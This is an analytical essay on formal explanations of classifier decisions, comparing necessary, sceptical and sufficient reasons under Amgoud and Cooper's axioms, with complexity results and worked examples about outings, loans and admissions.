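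The jump for decision diagrams is surprising because, with two classes, a condition is necessary for approval exactly when its negation is sufficient for rejection. The two checks differ in difficulty when a condition is made of several statements. Each statement in a necessary condition must be true of the whole class, so the statements can be checked one at a time. A sufficient condition has to be checked as a whole, because its statements may guarantee the class only in combination.

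The hardness proof relies on statements that two features are equal. Calautti and colleagues take a logical formula and give each occurrence of a variable its own feature, which makes the formula easy to represent as a decision diagram. The condition then requires all copies of each variable to be equal. Checking that this condition guarantees a "no" amounts to proving that the original formula can never be true, a standard co-NP-complete problem. If the condition only fixed the values of some features, one could check this by following the remaining branches of the diagram to see whether any led to the other class.

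The problem stays easy for perceptrons because each feature contributes separately to the total. One can find the largest number of instances that a sufficient condition can cover by fixing features in decreasing order of weight magnitude, each at the value that favours the class, until the remaining features can no longer change the outcome.

### When a global question is easier than a local one

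Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that whether explaining a whole classifier is harder than explaining one decision depends on the question and the classifier. Their global explanations cover all instances of all classes, rather than giving a condition on one class. They call a set of features globally sufficient if, for every instance, the class stays the same whenever those features keep their values.

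A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a classifier has only one minimal globally sufficient set. If two sets S and T are both globally sufficient, changing the features outside S never changes the class, and neither does changing those outside T. We can change everything outside their overlap in two steps, one for each set, so the overlap is globally sufficient too. We can therefore find the smallest set by dropping unneeded features one at a time, in any order. For a single decision, the order can determine whether the result is the smallest reason or just one from which nothing more can be dropped.

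The table gives a selection of their results for binary features. In each cell, the cost for one instance comes before the cost for all instances:

| Question | Binary decision diagrams | Neural networks | Perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete / polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete / co-NP-complete | polynomial / co-NP-complete |
| Is a feature redundant? | co-NP-complete / polynomial | Π₂ᵖ-complete / co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete / co-NP-complete |
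| Is a feature necessary? | polynomial / polynomial | polynomial / co-NP-complete | polynomial / polynomial |

A feature is redundant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. For decision diagrams and neural networks, the global versions of the first two questions are easier because there is only one minimal set.

To check whether a binary feature is necessary to one decision, we only have to change it and run the classifier again. Checking whether it is necessary for every instance is harder for a neural network, because it may require a search through exponentially many instances.

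Bassan and colleagues call a feature globally necessary if changing it flips the decision for every instance. Calautti and colleagues pointed out the following year that such a feature is not the same as a core literal. The entrance exam is not globally necessary, because the small admissions classifier rejects a first-time applicant with neither work experience nor good grades whether or not that person passed the exam. But if a classifier outputs "yes" exactly when X and Y agree, both features are globally necessary, although neither class has a core literal.

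The definition of "global" also affects how hard checking is for perceptrons. Checking a sufficient condition for one class is in L, while checking a globally sufficient set is co-NP-complete. To check the condition, one gives every free feature the value least favorable to the class and sees whether the total still yields that class. To check the set, one must also consider every combination of values for the features in it, since some combination may bring the total close enough to the threshold for the other features to change the decision. Finding such a combination can be as hard as subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a given list add up to a target.

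## Axioms that separate "some change" from "every change", 2026

Anyone who violates a global necessary reason always leaves the class, but many classes have no such reason. Amgoud and Cooper looked for a similar guarantee for a single instance. They take an axiomatic approach, in which they list properties that an explanation might be expected to have, prove which conflict, and describe all the explanations that have a given combination.

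### Five axioms for necessary reasons

Amgoud and Cooper define an explainer as a function L that takes a query Q and returns a set of explanations. The query consists of an instance x, the classifier κ, and the features with their domains. Each explanation E is a set of literals, with at most one value per feature, which need not belong to the instance.

The set x ⊖ E contains the instances that differ from x in every literal of E and in no others. If x is "freezing, reading" and E is {freezing}, then x ⊖ E contains "hot, reading" and "mild, reading".

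Five of the nine axioms matter for necessary reasons. In the last three rows, the condition applies to every explanation E that L returns:

| Axiom | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | there is always at least one explanation | L(Q) ≠ ∅ |
| Non-Triviality | no explanation is empty | ∅ ∉ L(Q) |
| Feasibility | the explanation is part of the instance | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | the explanation contains only core literals of the instance's class | E ⊆ Core(κ(x)) |
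| Sceptical Validity | every change to all of E, and to nothing else, flips the decision | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for all y in x ⊖ E |

Of the other four, Equivalence requires all instances of a class to get the same explanations. The remaining three are meant for explanations that give new values. Novelty requires that E share no literal with x. Weak Validity requires that the decision change when the values in E replace those in x. Strong Validity requires that no instance containing E have the same class as x.

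Coreness implies Feasibility, because every member of a class has all of that class's core literals. Sceptical Validity implies Non-Triviality, because an instance that doesn't differ from x is x itself and so has the same class.

Amgoud and Cooper take Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness from *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* and describe the other six axioms as novel. But slides from a March talk by Amgoud (2022) already list one of the six, Feasibility, among the axioms for necessary reasons. Ji and Darwiche also had Feasibility in mind in 2023 when they noted that an earlier study rules out explanations with lists of values.

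### Sceptical necessary reasons

A sceptical necessary reason for the decision on x is a part E of x such that every instance in x ⊖ E gets a different class. We can work out the sceptical reasons for all nine days in the outings example by checking each part of each instance against the table. The last column gives the subset-minimal necessary reasons, which require only that some change flip the decision:

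| Day | Outing | Sceptical necessary reasons | Subset-minimal necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, any activity | beach | hot; hot together with the activity | hot |
| mild, climbing | mountain | mild; climbing | mild; climbing |
| freezing, skiing | mountain | freezing; skiing | freezing; skiing |
| freezing, climbing | cinema | freezing | freezing; climbing |
| mild, skiing | cinema | mild | mild; skiing |
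| freezing, reading | cinema | none | freezing; reading |
| mild, reading | cinema | none | mild; reading |

On a "hot, climbing" day there are two sceptical reasons, {hot} and {hot, climbing}. The second includes the activity, which makes no difference on a hot day, but it still counts because the definition does not require reasons to be minimal. Amgoud and Cooper leave describing explainers that return only minimal reasons to future work.

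Seven of the nine days have a sceptical reason, whereas only the three beach days have a global one. The local approach adds a reason for "freezing, climbing", for example. Freezing weather is not a core literal of the cinema, but a friend who likes climbing would go to the beach in hot weather and the mountain in mild weather, so any change of temperature rules out the cinema. A friend who likes reading would also go to the cinema in mild weather, so "freezing, reading" has no sceptical reason.

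### Why three of the axioms cannot hold together

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer satisfies Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity for every query. "Freezing, reading" is enough to prove it. By Feasibility, the explanation must be one of the four parts of this instance, counting the empty one. Each part has a change that still leads to the cinema:

| Candidate explanation | Changed instance that is still a cinema day |
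|---|---|
| nothing | freezing, reading (no change) |
| freezing | mild, reading |
| reading | freezing, climbing |
| freezing and reading | mild, skiing |

Sceptical Validity therefore excludes all four candidates. The explainer has nothing left to return, which violates Success.

The proof in Amgoud and Cooper's appendix uses a smaller classifier with six instances. The first feature is 0 or 1, the second is 0, 1 or 2, and only the instance (0, 1) is in class 1. For the instance x = (0, 0), changing the second feature to 1 flips the decision, but changing it to 2 does not, and neither does any other set of changes. The same construction works whenever at least one feature has three or more values. One instance that differs from x only in that feature gets its own class, and all other instances are in the class of x.

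The three axioms conflict only when some feature has more than two values. Amgoud and Cooper require a classifier to use at least two classes, so some instance y has a different class from x. If all features are binary, there is only one way to change all the literals of x that y lacks, and it produces y. Those literals therefore form a sceptical reason, and the axioms are compatible.

Numerical features are a particular problem because they can change in a direction that leaves the decision the same. In Ji and Darwiche's example of the 42-year-old with a BMI of 28, the decision stays "yes" if the age becomes 30, the BMI becomes 32, or both, so this person has no sceptical reason.

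Loan decisions often have this structure. Suppose a bank's classifier never approves a rejected applicant because their income has fallen or their debts have grown. Alice earns $20,000 and the classifier rejects her. It would also reject her at $10,000, so "income is $20,000" is not a sceptical necessary reason. The same is true of any set of features that could all be worse, since making them all worse leaves her rejected. A sceptical reason for her rejection would have to include a feature that already has its worst possible value, so an applicant who could be worse off in every respect has no sceptical reason.

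### What the weaker reasons satisfy

Subset-minimal necessary reasons always exist if the classifier uses at least two classes. Some instance y then has a different class from x, and changing the literals of x that y lacks to match y flips the decision. Because this set of literals is finite, it has a minimal subset for which some change still flips the decision.

Amgoud and Cooper use an explainer of this kind in their appendix to prove that Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility are compatible. For every y in another class, it returns the literals of x that y lacks. They describe it as less informative than an explainer that returns the new values. They also show that an explainer with these three properties satisfies none of the other six axioms, so one that gives "some change" reasons can satisfy at most three of the nine.

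An explainer can achieve that score without using the classifier, so we learn little about such reasons from it. For example, an explainer that always returns the friend's favourite activity satisfies the same three axioms, because it answers every query with a non-empty part of the instance, even though the activity makes no difference on hot days. None of the nine axioms requires at least one y in x ⊖ E to have a different class. Adding that requirement as a tenth axiom could let the framework distinguish subset-minimal reasons, which guarantee such a y, from arbitrary literals, which do not.

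Amgoud and Cooper also say that subset-minimal reasons are sceptical when all features are binary or when core literals exist. The first condition is enough, but the second is not. Suppose a bank approves exactly the applicants who have a job and either no debt or a small debt. "Employed" is a core literal of approval. An employed applicant without debt has two subset-minimal reasons, "employed" and "no debt". The second is not sceptical, because the bank would still approve the applicant with a small debt. A core literal guarantees that one of the subset-minimal reasons is sceptical, but the others may not be.

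### The representation theorems

A representation theorem identifies the explainers that satisfy a given set of axioms. One such theorem links global necessary reasons to Coreness and Non-Triviality. In another, Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies Feasibility and Sceptical Validity exactly when every explanation it returns is a sceptical necessary reason.

The proof for sceptical reasons is short because the two axioms together restate the definition. Both theorems describe explainers that return only reasons of the right kind, including explainers that omit some of those reasons. An explainer that always returns nothing satisfies every axiom except Success, so it belongs to both families.

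Every global necessary reason is also a sceptical necessary reason for each instance of the class. If E is a non-empty set of core literals, any instance in x ⊖ E lacks a core literal, so it cannot be in the class. The converse fails for "mild, climbing", which has two sceptical reasons and no global one.

Without Feasibility, Sceptical Validity can hold trivially. If E contains a literal that x does not have, no instance can differ from x in exactly the literals of E, so the set x ⊖ E is empty and any statement about all its members is true. For example, an explainer could return "mild" as an explanation for "freezing, reading" without violating Sceptical Validity, even though changing the weather to mild leaves the outing at the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper prove the general result that Novelty and Non-Triviality together imply Sceptical Validity. Every kind of explanation they compare satisfies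 Sceptical Validity, but for the kinds made up of new values, we can infer nothing from this about what the changes do.

These other kinds are what Amgoud and Cooper call sufficient reasons, in their unusual sense of values that lead to a different class. A global sufficient reason is a set of literals that rules out the current class in whatever instance it occurs. A sceptical sufficient reason must also share no literal with the instance. A credulous sufficient reason consists of the new values in some instance that has another class. For "freezing, reading", "hot" is a reason of all three kinds, since no hot day is a cinema day. "Skiing" is only a credulous reason, because "mild, skiing" is a cinema day. Despite its name, a credulous reason is a complete instruction: if the friend takes up skiing and the weather stays freezing, the outing is certain to change. Credulous reasons always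 exist, and Amgoud and Cooper show that explainers which look for the closest instance with another class return reasons of this kind. (Their list of minimal credulous reasons for "mild, climbing" contains only "hot" and "reading". "Freezing" and "skiing" belong there too, since either leads to the cinema, and both appear in the paper's full list of credulous reasons for the same day.)

### Avoiding the conflict with lists of values

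Of the three conflicting axioms, sceptical necessary reasons give up Success and subset-minimal ones give up Sceptical Validity. The general necessary reasons that Ji and Darwiche had proposed three years earlier give up Feasibility:

| | Always exists | Uses only the instance's own values | Every violation flips the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical necessary reason | no | yes | yes |
| Subset-minimal necessary reason | yes | yes | no |
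| General necessary reason | yes | no | yes |

For the instance "freezing, reading", the general reason "freezing or mild" avoids the conflict because it includes "mild", a value the instance does not have. A general reason always exists because a subset-minimal reason always exists, and Ji and Darwiche proved that every subset-minimal reason comes from a general reason.

In Alice's case, if the bank approves her exactly when her income is at least $35,000, the general reason is "income below $35,000". Her income could fall to $10,000 without violating this reason.

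Amgoud and Cooper's framework excludes these reasons before any axiom applies, because it defines an explanation as a set of literals with one value per feature. Their review of earlier necessary reasons does not mention Ji and Darwiche's. The impossibility theorem is correct, but it covers only explanations limited to one value per feature, and much of the conflict comes from that restriction.

### Adding a feature can break the guarantee

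Adding features to a set can destroy the "every change" guarantee, as it does for "mild, climbing", but it always preserves the weaker property that some change flips the decision, provided the extra features may keep their values. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* calls any set with the weaker property a weak contrastive explanation, whether or not it is minimal.

The difference matters for the method that drops features one at a time. If we test for the "every change" guarantee on a "mild, climbing" day, the full set fails the first test because changing both features to "freezing, skiing" still gives a mountain day, even though either feature alone would pass.

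The method can also stop too early. Suppose a lamp has three switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. All three are down, so the lamp is off. Flipping all three turns it on, so the full set passes the test. Flipping only two leaves the lamp off, so no pair passes, and the method stops with all three switches even though any one would have been enough. This happens because the test requires every feature in the set to change, not because of larger domains, since the features here are binary. If each switch in the set could either move or stay, a pair would pass, because flipping one of the two turns the lamp on, and the method would continue to a single switch.

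With binary features, this looser test finds the minimal sceptical reasons, which are the same as the contrastive explanations. When features have more than two possible values, it finds only sets of features for which some change succeeds. Every sceptical reason contains such a set but may need more features, so one pass of deletions does not reliably find a sceptical reason.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, describe the same obstacle for probabilistic explanations. They fix the features outside a set, give those inside it random values, and ask whether the decision flips with at least a given probability. They prove that this probability, averaged over all instances, never falls when the set grows, so dropping features one at a time always ends in a minimal set. For a single instance, the probability can fall. On a "freezing, climbing" day, if all values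 are equally likely, a random temperature flips the decision with probability 2/3. Choosing the activity at random as well reduces this to 5/9, because four of the nine days are cinema days. With a threshold of 0.6, the temperature alone therefore qualifies, but the temperature and activity together do not.

Bassan and colleagues write that a threshold of 1 gives back the ordinary definitions. This is right for sufficient reasons, but for contrastive reasons a threshold of 1 would require every random draw to flip the decision, even one that repeats the original instance. They state the ordinary contrastive definition with "there exists", so it corresponds to any probability above zero.

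### The cost of checking and finding reasons

Amgoud and Cooper ask how hard it is to check a proposed explanation and to find one, for classifiers given as arbitrary logical formulas. "Linear" in this table means linear in the number of features, apart from the time needed to run the classifier once:

| Kind of reason | Checking, binary features | Checking, larger domains | Finding, binary features |
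|---|---|---|---|
| global necessary | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| sceptical necessary | linear | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| global sufficient | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| sceptical sufficient | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | linear |
| credulous sufficient | linear | linear | NP-hard |

(The theorem states the larger-domain results only for sceptical necessary and credulous sufficient reasons. The other three follow, because binary features are a special case and a counterexample is still quick to check.)

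To check a sceptical necessary reason with binary features, we make the only possible change and run the classifier. With three values per feature, a reason with n features has 2<sup>n</sup> possible changes. Amgoud and Cooper prove that there is no general shortcut by turning a standard hard problem, whether a formula Ψ is true under every assignment, into a question about sceptical reasons:

1. Give each variable of Ψ a feature with the values 0, 1 and 2.
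2. Let the instance have the value 2 everywhere, and put it in class 0.
3. For an instance made up only of 0s and 1s, let the class be 1 if Ψ is true and 0 if it is false.
4. Ask whether the whole instance is a sceptical necessary reason.

Changing every feature produces each combination of 0s and 1s, so the answer is yes exactly when Ψ is always true.

The same construction shows that it is NP-complete to check whether some change to exactly these features flips the decision, because the question becomes whether Ψ can be true.

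Sceptical reasons may not exist when domains are larger, and deciding whether an instance has one is harder still. A similar construction shows that this problem, which Amgoud and Cooper do not address, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Take a formula Ψ with two groups of yes-or-no variables, A and B. Deciding whether some setting of A makes Ψ true for every setting of B is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Let each A variable be a binary feature whose value in the instance is 0, and let each B variable be a feature with possible values 0, 1 and 2 whose value in the instance is 2. The classifier keeps the original class if any B feature is still 2, and otherwise flips exactly when Ψ is true. A sceptical reason must then contain all the B features. The A features it contains are the variables to set to 1, and with A set this way, Ψ must be true for every setting of B.

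Some kinds of classifier can be much easier, as Amgoud and Cooper acknowledge. For a decision tree, we can check a sceptical reason quickly, however large the domains are. For each leaf with the original class, we check whether an instance could reach it with new values for all the features in the reason and old values for the rest. Each path restricts each feature separately, so we don't need to try combinations of values.

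### Checking that no smaller change would do

One of the linear-time results is wrong. It concerns an explainer that returns new values for a subset-minimal set of features, meaning that the new values flip the decision and no change to a proper subset of those features does. According to the theorem, one can check such an explanation in linear time, but the proof in Amgoud and Cooper's appendix tests only whether the decision flips. For "freezing, reading", this test would accept "hot, skiing", which leads to the beach but isn't minimal, because hot weather alone would have been enough.

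Testing the second condition requires ruling out every smaller change that flips the decision. Dropping one feature from the change and rerunning the classifier is not enough. In the lamp example, flipping all three switches would pass that test, although flipping one would do.

Elsewhere in the same proof, Amgoud and Cooper construct a classifier that shows how hard it is to check that a change is minimal. It has n binary features and one extra feature, and it returns 1 when either a formula Φ is true of the first n features and the extra feature is 1, or all the features are 1. In the instance to be explained, all the features are 0. Changing them all to 1 flips the decision, and in the appendix Amgoud and Cooper treat this change as minimal whatever Φ is. But if any other assignment makes Φ true, using that assignment and setting the extra feature to 1 flips the decision with fewer changes.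 Checking minimality therefore requires proving that no such assignment exists, which makes the problem co-NP-complete. Amgoud and Cooper correctly give the same complexity for checking that a counterfactual changes the fewest possible features.

The appendix's method for finding such an explanation also leaves out minimality. It uses a solver to find any instance with another class and returns the new values, which may include unnecessary changes. The theorem's limit of n solver queries is still correct, because dropping features one at a time stays within that limit if the remaining features are free to change or stay the same. This difficulty doesn't arise for decision trees with binary features. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* gives a polynomial-time method for listing every contrastive explanation, so a proposed one can be checked by looking for its features in the list.

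## Is a reason that only says a change exists of use to a person?

For a decision tree with binary features, a program can list every subset-minimal necessary reason in polynomial time. But Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons are generally of no use to a human user, because they "merely guarantee that some change exists, without specifying which one". They make this objection in a few sentences of a review of earlier work, where they apply it to the contrastive explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues and to Liu and Lorini's version. They make exceptions for cases in which all the features are binary and cases in which core literals exist.

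The objection is strongest for a person who wants a different outcome and receives nothing but a list of features to change.

### One working change in 64

Suppose a reason includes three features with five possible values each. Each feature can take four new values, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to change all three. The reason guarantees that at least one of these changes flips the decision.

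For some classifiers, a necessary reason guarantees only that some change to its features would alter the decision. Suppose a classifier has three features, A, B and C, with values from 1 to 5, and accepts only A = 4, B = 2, C = 5. An applicant with a 1 for every feature is rejected and must change all three to be accepted, so the only subset-minimal necessary reason is all three together. Exactly one of the 64 ways to change all three works. A random guess succeeds about 1.6% of the time, and someone who tries the changes one by one, without repeating any, needs 32.5 attempts on average.

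A second classifier accepts everyone with no 1 for any feature. It rejects the same applicant for the same necessary reason, but all 64 changes work. The sufficient reasons are also the same, because a single 1 is enough for rejection in both classifiers. An applicant given all the reasons of both kinds still couldn't tell whether only one of the 64 changes would work or all of them would.

Even so, the reason narrows the applicant's search. Of the 124 possible instances other than the applicant's own, 60 leave at least one of the three features unchanged, and the applicant can ignore them. The reduction is larger if the classifier has more features. With ten features of five values each, there are 8,440 ways to change at most three, and a reason with three features narrows the search to 64.

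Whether 64 is few enough depends on how often a person can try. A programmer who can rerun the classifier will test them all in a moment, but someone who can apply for a loan only once a year will not.

### The two exceptions

The exception for binary features is correct, and it covers everything that Liu and Lorini define, because their logic has only binary inputs. The objection therefore applies to only one of its two targets. Liu and Lorini also prove the counterfactual that if all the literals in a contrastive explanation changed, the decision would be different. They follow the philosopher David Lewis in interpreting "would" by looking at the closest instances in which the condition is true, which here are those that share the most feature values with the original.

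Lewis's interpretation supports the objection once features have more than two values. By this measure, hot and mild weather are equally close to freezing weather, so switching to either would have to change the decision for "freezing, reading", but switching to mild weather doesn't.

The earlier example of the bank that approves employed applicants with no debt or a small debt shows that the exception for core literals is too broad.

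Taken literally, the exception would exempt almost any classifier. Suppose we add a third feature to the outings, whether the friends have a car, and a fourth class, staying at home, for all days without a car. "Has a car" is now core to the beach, the mountain and the cinema. For "freezing, reading, has a car", the temperature alone and the activity alone are still subset-minimal reasons. Changing the weather to mild or the activity to climbing still leads to the cinema, so the new core literal has made neither reason more useful.

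Each core literal is a subset-minimal reason on its own, so no larger subset-minimal reason can contain it. The exception should therefore cover only reasons that consist of a single core literal.

### When people know which values are better

The college applicant with a medium GPA and a failed essay could guess the right change because people know that high grades are better than low ones. That guess is safe if the classifier is monotonic, which means that improving a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

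Suppose a monotonic classifier rejects somebody, and Y is a subset-minimal necessary reason for the rejection. Two things follow:

1. Every successful change to Y improves every feature in Y. If a successful change made one feature worse, putting that feature back to its old value would be an improvement, so the classifier would still accept the person. A smaller set of changes would then have been enough, and Y would not be minimal.
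2. Moving every feature in Y to its best value is certain to succeed. At least one change to Y works, and the best values are at least as good as the values in that change.

Take an applicant who scores 3 out of 5 on each of three features, all of which belong to the reason. There are 64 ways to change all three scores, but only eight raise every score. Raising all three to 5 is sure to change the decision, so the applicant has a plan even though the reason doesn't specify new values.

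The same applicant has no sceptical reason, because all three scores could get worse. So the reason that guarantees only that some change would alter the outcome is more useful when the order of the values is known and the classifier respects it.

The plan may require a bigger change than necessary. Alice earns $20,000 and would get her loan if she earned $35,000. From the reason "income is $20,000", she can work out that the highest income on the bank's scale would be enough, but not that $35,000 would be.

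People also can't always rely on an order among a feature's values. Blood types have no order, and the decisions of State and colleagues' census classifier did not follow the order of capital gains.

### Finding out that nothing will help

Any change that flips a decision must alter every feature in at least one subset-minimal necessary reason. A full list of these reasons can therefore show that nothing a person can do will flip the decision, if every reason contains a feature that the person cannot change.

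In Darwiche and Ji's example of a rejected college applicant, each of the three necessary reasons includes the interview or the essay. If the college lets nobody repeat either one, retaking the SAT or earning better grades would not reverse the rejection. The applicant can be certain of this without knowing any of the new values that would.

Susan, the patient in Ji and Darwiche's example, cannot change her age or her blood type. Each of her necessary reasons contains at least one of these, so losing weight will not stop the classifier from flagging her. Her general necessary reasons list the values that would change the decision, but she still cannot act on them.

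This inference doesn't hold for a list of sceptical reasons, because an empty list may mean only that some changes fail, as it does for "freezing, reading".

The inference needs the whole list, which can be long. If a program is given the features the person cannot change, it can skip the list and use a single solver query to check whether any instance with those features fixed gets a different class.

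### Bias and debugging

Some people who ask for an explanation are not trying to change their own data. Liu and Lorini's test for bias, for example, requires only that some change to protected features would flip the decision.

Their features are binary, but the test works just as well with more values. Suppose a bank records which of three ethnic groups an applicant belongs to and lends only to the third. For a rejected member of the first group, changing the group to the second would not alter the decision, but changing it to the third would. Ethnic group is therefore a subset-minimal necessary reason for the rejection, but not a sceptical one. The bank is plainly discriminating, and an auditor who looked only for sceptical reasons would miss it.

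Liu and Lorini discuss what Alice, the person in their example, could do after the classifier rejects her. Her gender is hard to change, so if she wants to be accepted, it is more practical to become a property owner. Her other option is "alleging the classifier as biased". For that complaint, she needs to show that her gender made a difference, but she doesn't need to know how to change it.

Ignatiev and colleagues used contrastive explanations in a similar way in their experiment with real and fake digits. XGBoost's own importance scores highlighted a blob of pixels that covered most of the picture. SHAP's scores were more focused, but they didn't make clear why pixels at the edge mattered. With the contrastive explanations, the researchers found a defect in the fakes, grey pixels at the edge, without knowing which brightness levels would flip the decision.

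The claim that such a reason is "of no use to a human user" is therefore too strong, although it is fair for many people who want a different outcome when the values have no known order.

### Supplying the missing values

In their abstract, Ignatiev and colleagues describe answering a "Why Not?" question as finding "a change of feature values that guarantee a change of prediction". Their basic definition leaves out the values, but they describe the result of their targeted version as a minimal set of feature-value pairs. Even in the basic version, the solver finds a working change when it finds a reason, and that change can be reported.

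Methods that do not search for a flipped instance, such as Darwiche and Ji's, can find one afterwards with one more query. The query keeps every feature outside the reason fixed and searches for an instance with a different class, which exists by definition. For the classifier that accepts a single instance, the query returns A = 4, B = 2, C = 5, so the applicant can ignore the other 63 changes.

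This small addition changes how Amgoud and Cooper judge contrastive explanations, which their review discusses twice. In one place, they cite Cooper's 2023 paper with Joao Marques-Silva and describe contrastive explanations as minimal sets of features that must change to get a different decision. That description also fits the 2020 explanations. For comparison, they add the new values and classify the result as a credulous sufficient reason, the family to which they assign nearly all existing counterfactual explainers. In the other place, they discuss the 2020 explanations without new values and call them useless.

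A single working change may not suit the person who receives it, in which case a description of all the working changes would help more. Ji and Darwiche's general necessary reasons come close to this. For the two classifiers with features A, B and C, they are:

| Classifier | General necessary reason for rejecting the applicant with three 1s | Ways to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| accepts only A = 4, B = 2, C = 5 | A is not 4, or B is not 2, or C is not 5 | 1 |
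| accepts everyone without a 1 | A is 1, or B is 1, or C is 1 | 64 |

Every violation gets the applicant accepted. The ordinary reasons for the two rejections were identical, but these tell the classifiers apart.

Ji and Darwiche raised the same complaint about ordinary necessary reasons in 2023 and offered a remedy. Neither the conference version nor the longer version of Amgoud and Cooper's paper cites that work or the 2022 paper in which Darwiche and Ji acknowledged the same gap. The objection identifies a real gap in the 2020 definition, but it is out of date as a judgement on what was available by 2026.

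### What sceptical reasons offer instead

Amgoud and Cooper's alternative, the sceptical necessary reason, often does not exist. Under the classifier that accepts a single instance, none of the 124 rejected instances has one. The accepted instance has seven, because changing any non-empty set of its features leads to rejection, but that applicant has no reason to want a different outcome.

The pattern is reversed for the classifier that accepts everyone without a 1. Each of the 61 rejected instances has a sceptical reason, which is the set of features whose value is 1. None of the 64 accepted instances has a sceptical reason, because any set of features can change to other values without introducing a 1.

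The sceptical approach gives the applicant with three 1s a complete answer under the second classifier but no explanation under the first. A subset-minimal reason leaves them with 64 options under either classifier. If the complaint is that people cannot act on 64 options, giving them no explanation is hardly better.

Amgoud and Cooper accept that non-existence could be seen as a drawback. They reply that explanations with new values can have a similar problem, because some features, such as age, cannot change. An explainer that suggests only practical changes may therefore have nothing to suggest. That is true, but a sceptical reason can also consist of a person's age, so anyone who wants practical sceptical reasons has to accept both limitations.

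Having more than two classes also creates a difficulty, because a sceptical reason, like a core literal, does not determine which class the instance moves to. On a "mild, climbing" day the temperature is a sceptical reason, but a friend who would prefer the beach cannot tell from it whether to hope for hot or freezing weather. Someone who wants a particular outcome can make the same complaint about a sceptical reason that Amgoud and Cooper make about the weaker ones.

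If we merge the mountain and the cinema into one class, "not the beach", the question becomes precise. But "mild, climbing" then has no sceptical reason, because changing the weather to freezing leaves it in the merged class.

### What people prefer

Amgoud and Cooper also compare their five kinds of explanation with research on human preferences. They report that people generally prefer short, concise explanations, and cite work by Ruth Byrne, Jörg Cassens, Greta Warren and others. They then judge each kind by five criteria:

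- whether an explanation always exists;
- whether it conveys several pieces of information concisely;
- how many literals it has;
- how many explanations there are for each decision;
- how well it distinguishes an instance or class from others.

They conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, "seem more compatible with human preferences than sufficient reasons". They use "sufficient reasons" in their own sense, for explanations made up of new values. They base the comparison on the definitions and the outings example, and ran no experiment with users.

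A preference for short explanations does not favour sceptical reasons over the subset-minimal reasons that have been called useless. Every sceptical reason contains a subset-minimal reason, which is therefore no longer, and a subset-minimal reason always exists. Sceptical reasons are more concise in the sense that they convey more at the same length. A single literal such as "hot" covers every change of temperature, but the reader cannot draw the same conclusion from "freezing", which is just as short.

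Their example of how many explanations a person would receive also exaggerates the difference. For "hot, climbing", they count one global necessary reason, "hot", and eight global sufficient reasons. Six of the eight are complete descriptions of days, such as "mild, reading". These are redundant because each contains "mild" or "freezing", and either literal is a sufficient reason on its own. Removing them leaves one necessary reason and two sufficient ones. The gap would widen for a feature with many values, as they point out, because each new value would be a separate sufficient reason.

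In their introduction, Amgoud and Cooper cite Byrne's argument that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how they can achieve better outcomes. "You would have got the loan with an income of $35,000" shows Alice how. "Your income is $20,000" is a little shorter, but it leaves her to work out what change would get her the loan. A preference for guidance can therefore favour a different explanation from a preference for brevity. Evidence that people prefer short explanations does little to show whether they can act on a reason that gives no new values.

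An experiment to test whether such a reason is useful would have to tell every group about the same features. One group could receive only the names of the features to change, a second group the names and one working set of new values, and a third group the full lists of values. Everyone would then choose a change, and the researchers would count how often each group's changes flipped the decision. With binary features, the first two groups have the same information. With unordered features such as blood type, the first group has to guess. With ordered features such as grades, the first group's results would show how far common knowledge makes up for the missing values. Asking participants which explanation they liked would not be enough, because people may like a short explanation that leads them to the wrong change.

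### Changes that a person cannot make

Even an explanation that gives new feature values is useless to a person who cannot achieve them. Amgoud and Cooper say it is "of great importance" that people can change the features, but none of their nine axioms requires this. They treat it as an extra condition for choosing among the explanations in each family.

It may be better to apply this condition at the start, by removing the values that the person cannot reach before computing any reasons. This can remove the difference between "some change" and "every change". If the friend on the "freezing, reading" day is afraid of heights and will never take up climbing, the only other activity is skiing, which leads to the mountain. Every possible change of activity then flips the decision, so the activity becomes a sceptical reason.

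If the friend could instead climb but not ski, the activity would no longer be a necessary reason of either kind, because the only possible change would be to climbing, which still leads to the cinema on a freezing day. The original reason, "reading", is the same for both friends, but only one of them can use it.

Real changes may also affect more than one feature. Alice might raise her income by changing jobs, which would also reduce her time with her current employer. If the bank considers both, an explanation that assumes everything else stays the same may lead her to a second rejection. Amgoud and Cooper list a property called causality, which requires explanations to be consistent with known causal relations, but like practicality, it is not one of the axioms.

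Sceptical reasons can have the same problem. If the friend on a "mild, climbing" day prefers skiing whenever it is freezing, a drop to freezing also changes the activity to skiing, and the classifier still chooses the mountain.
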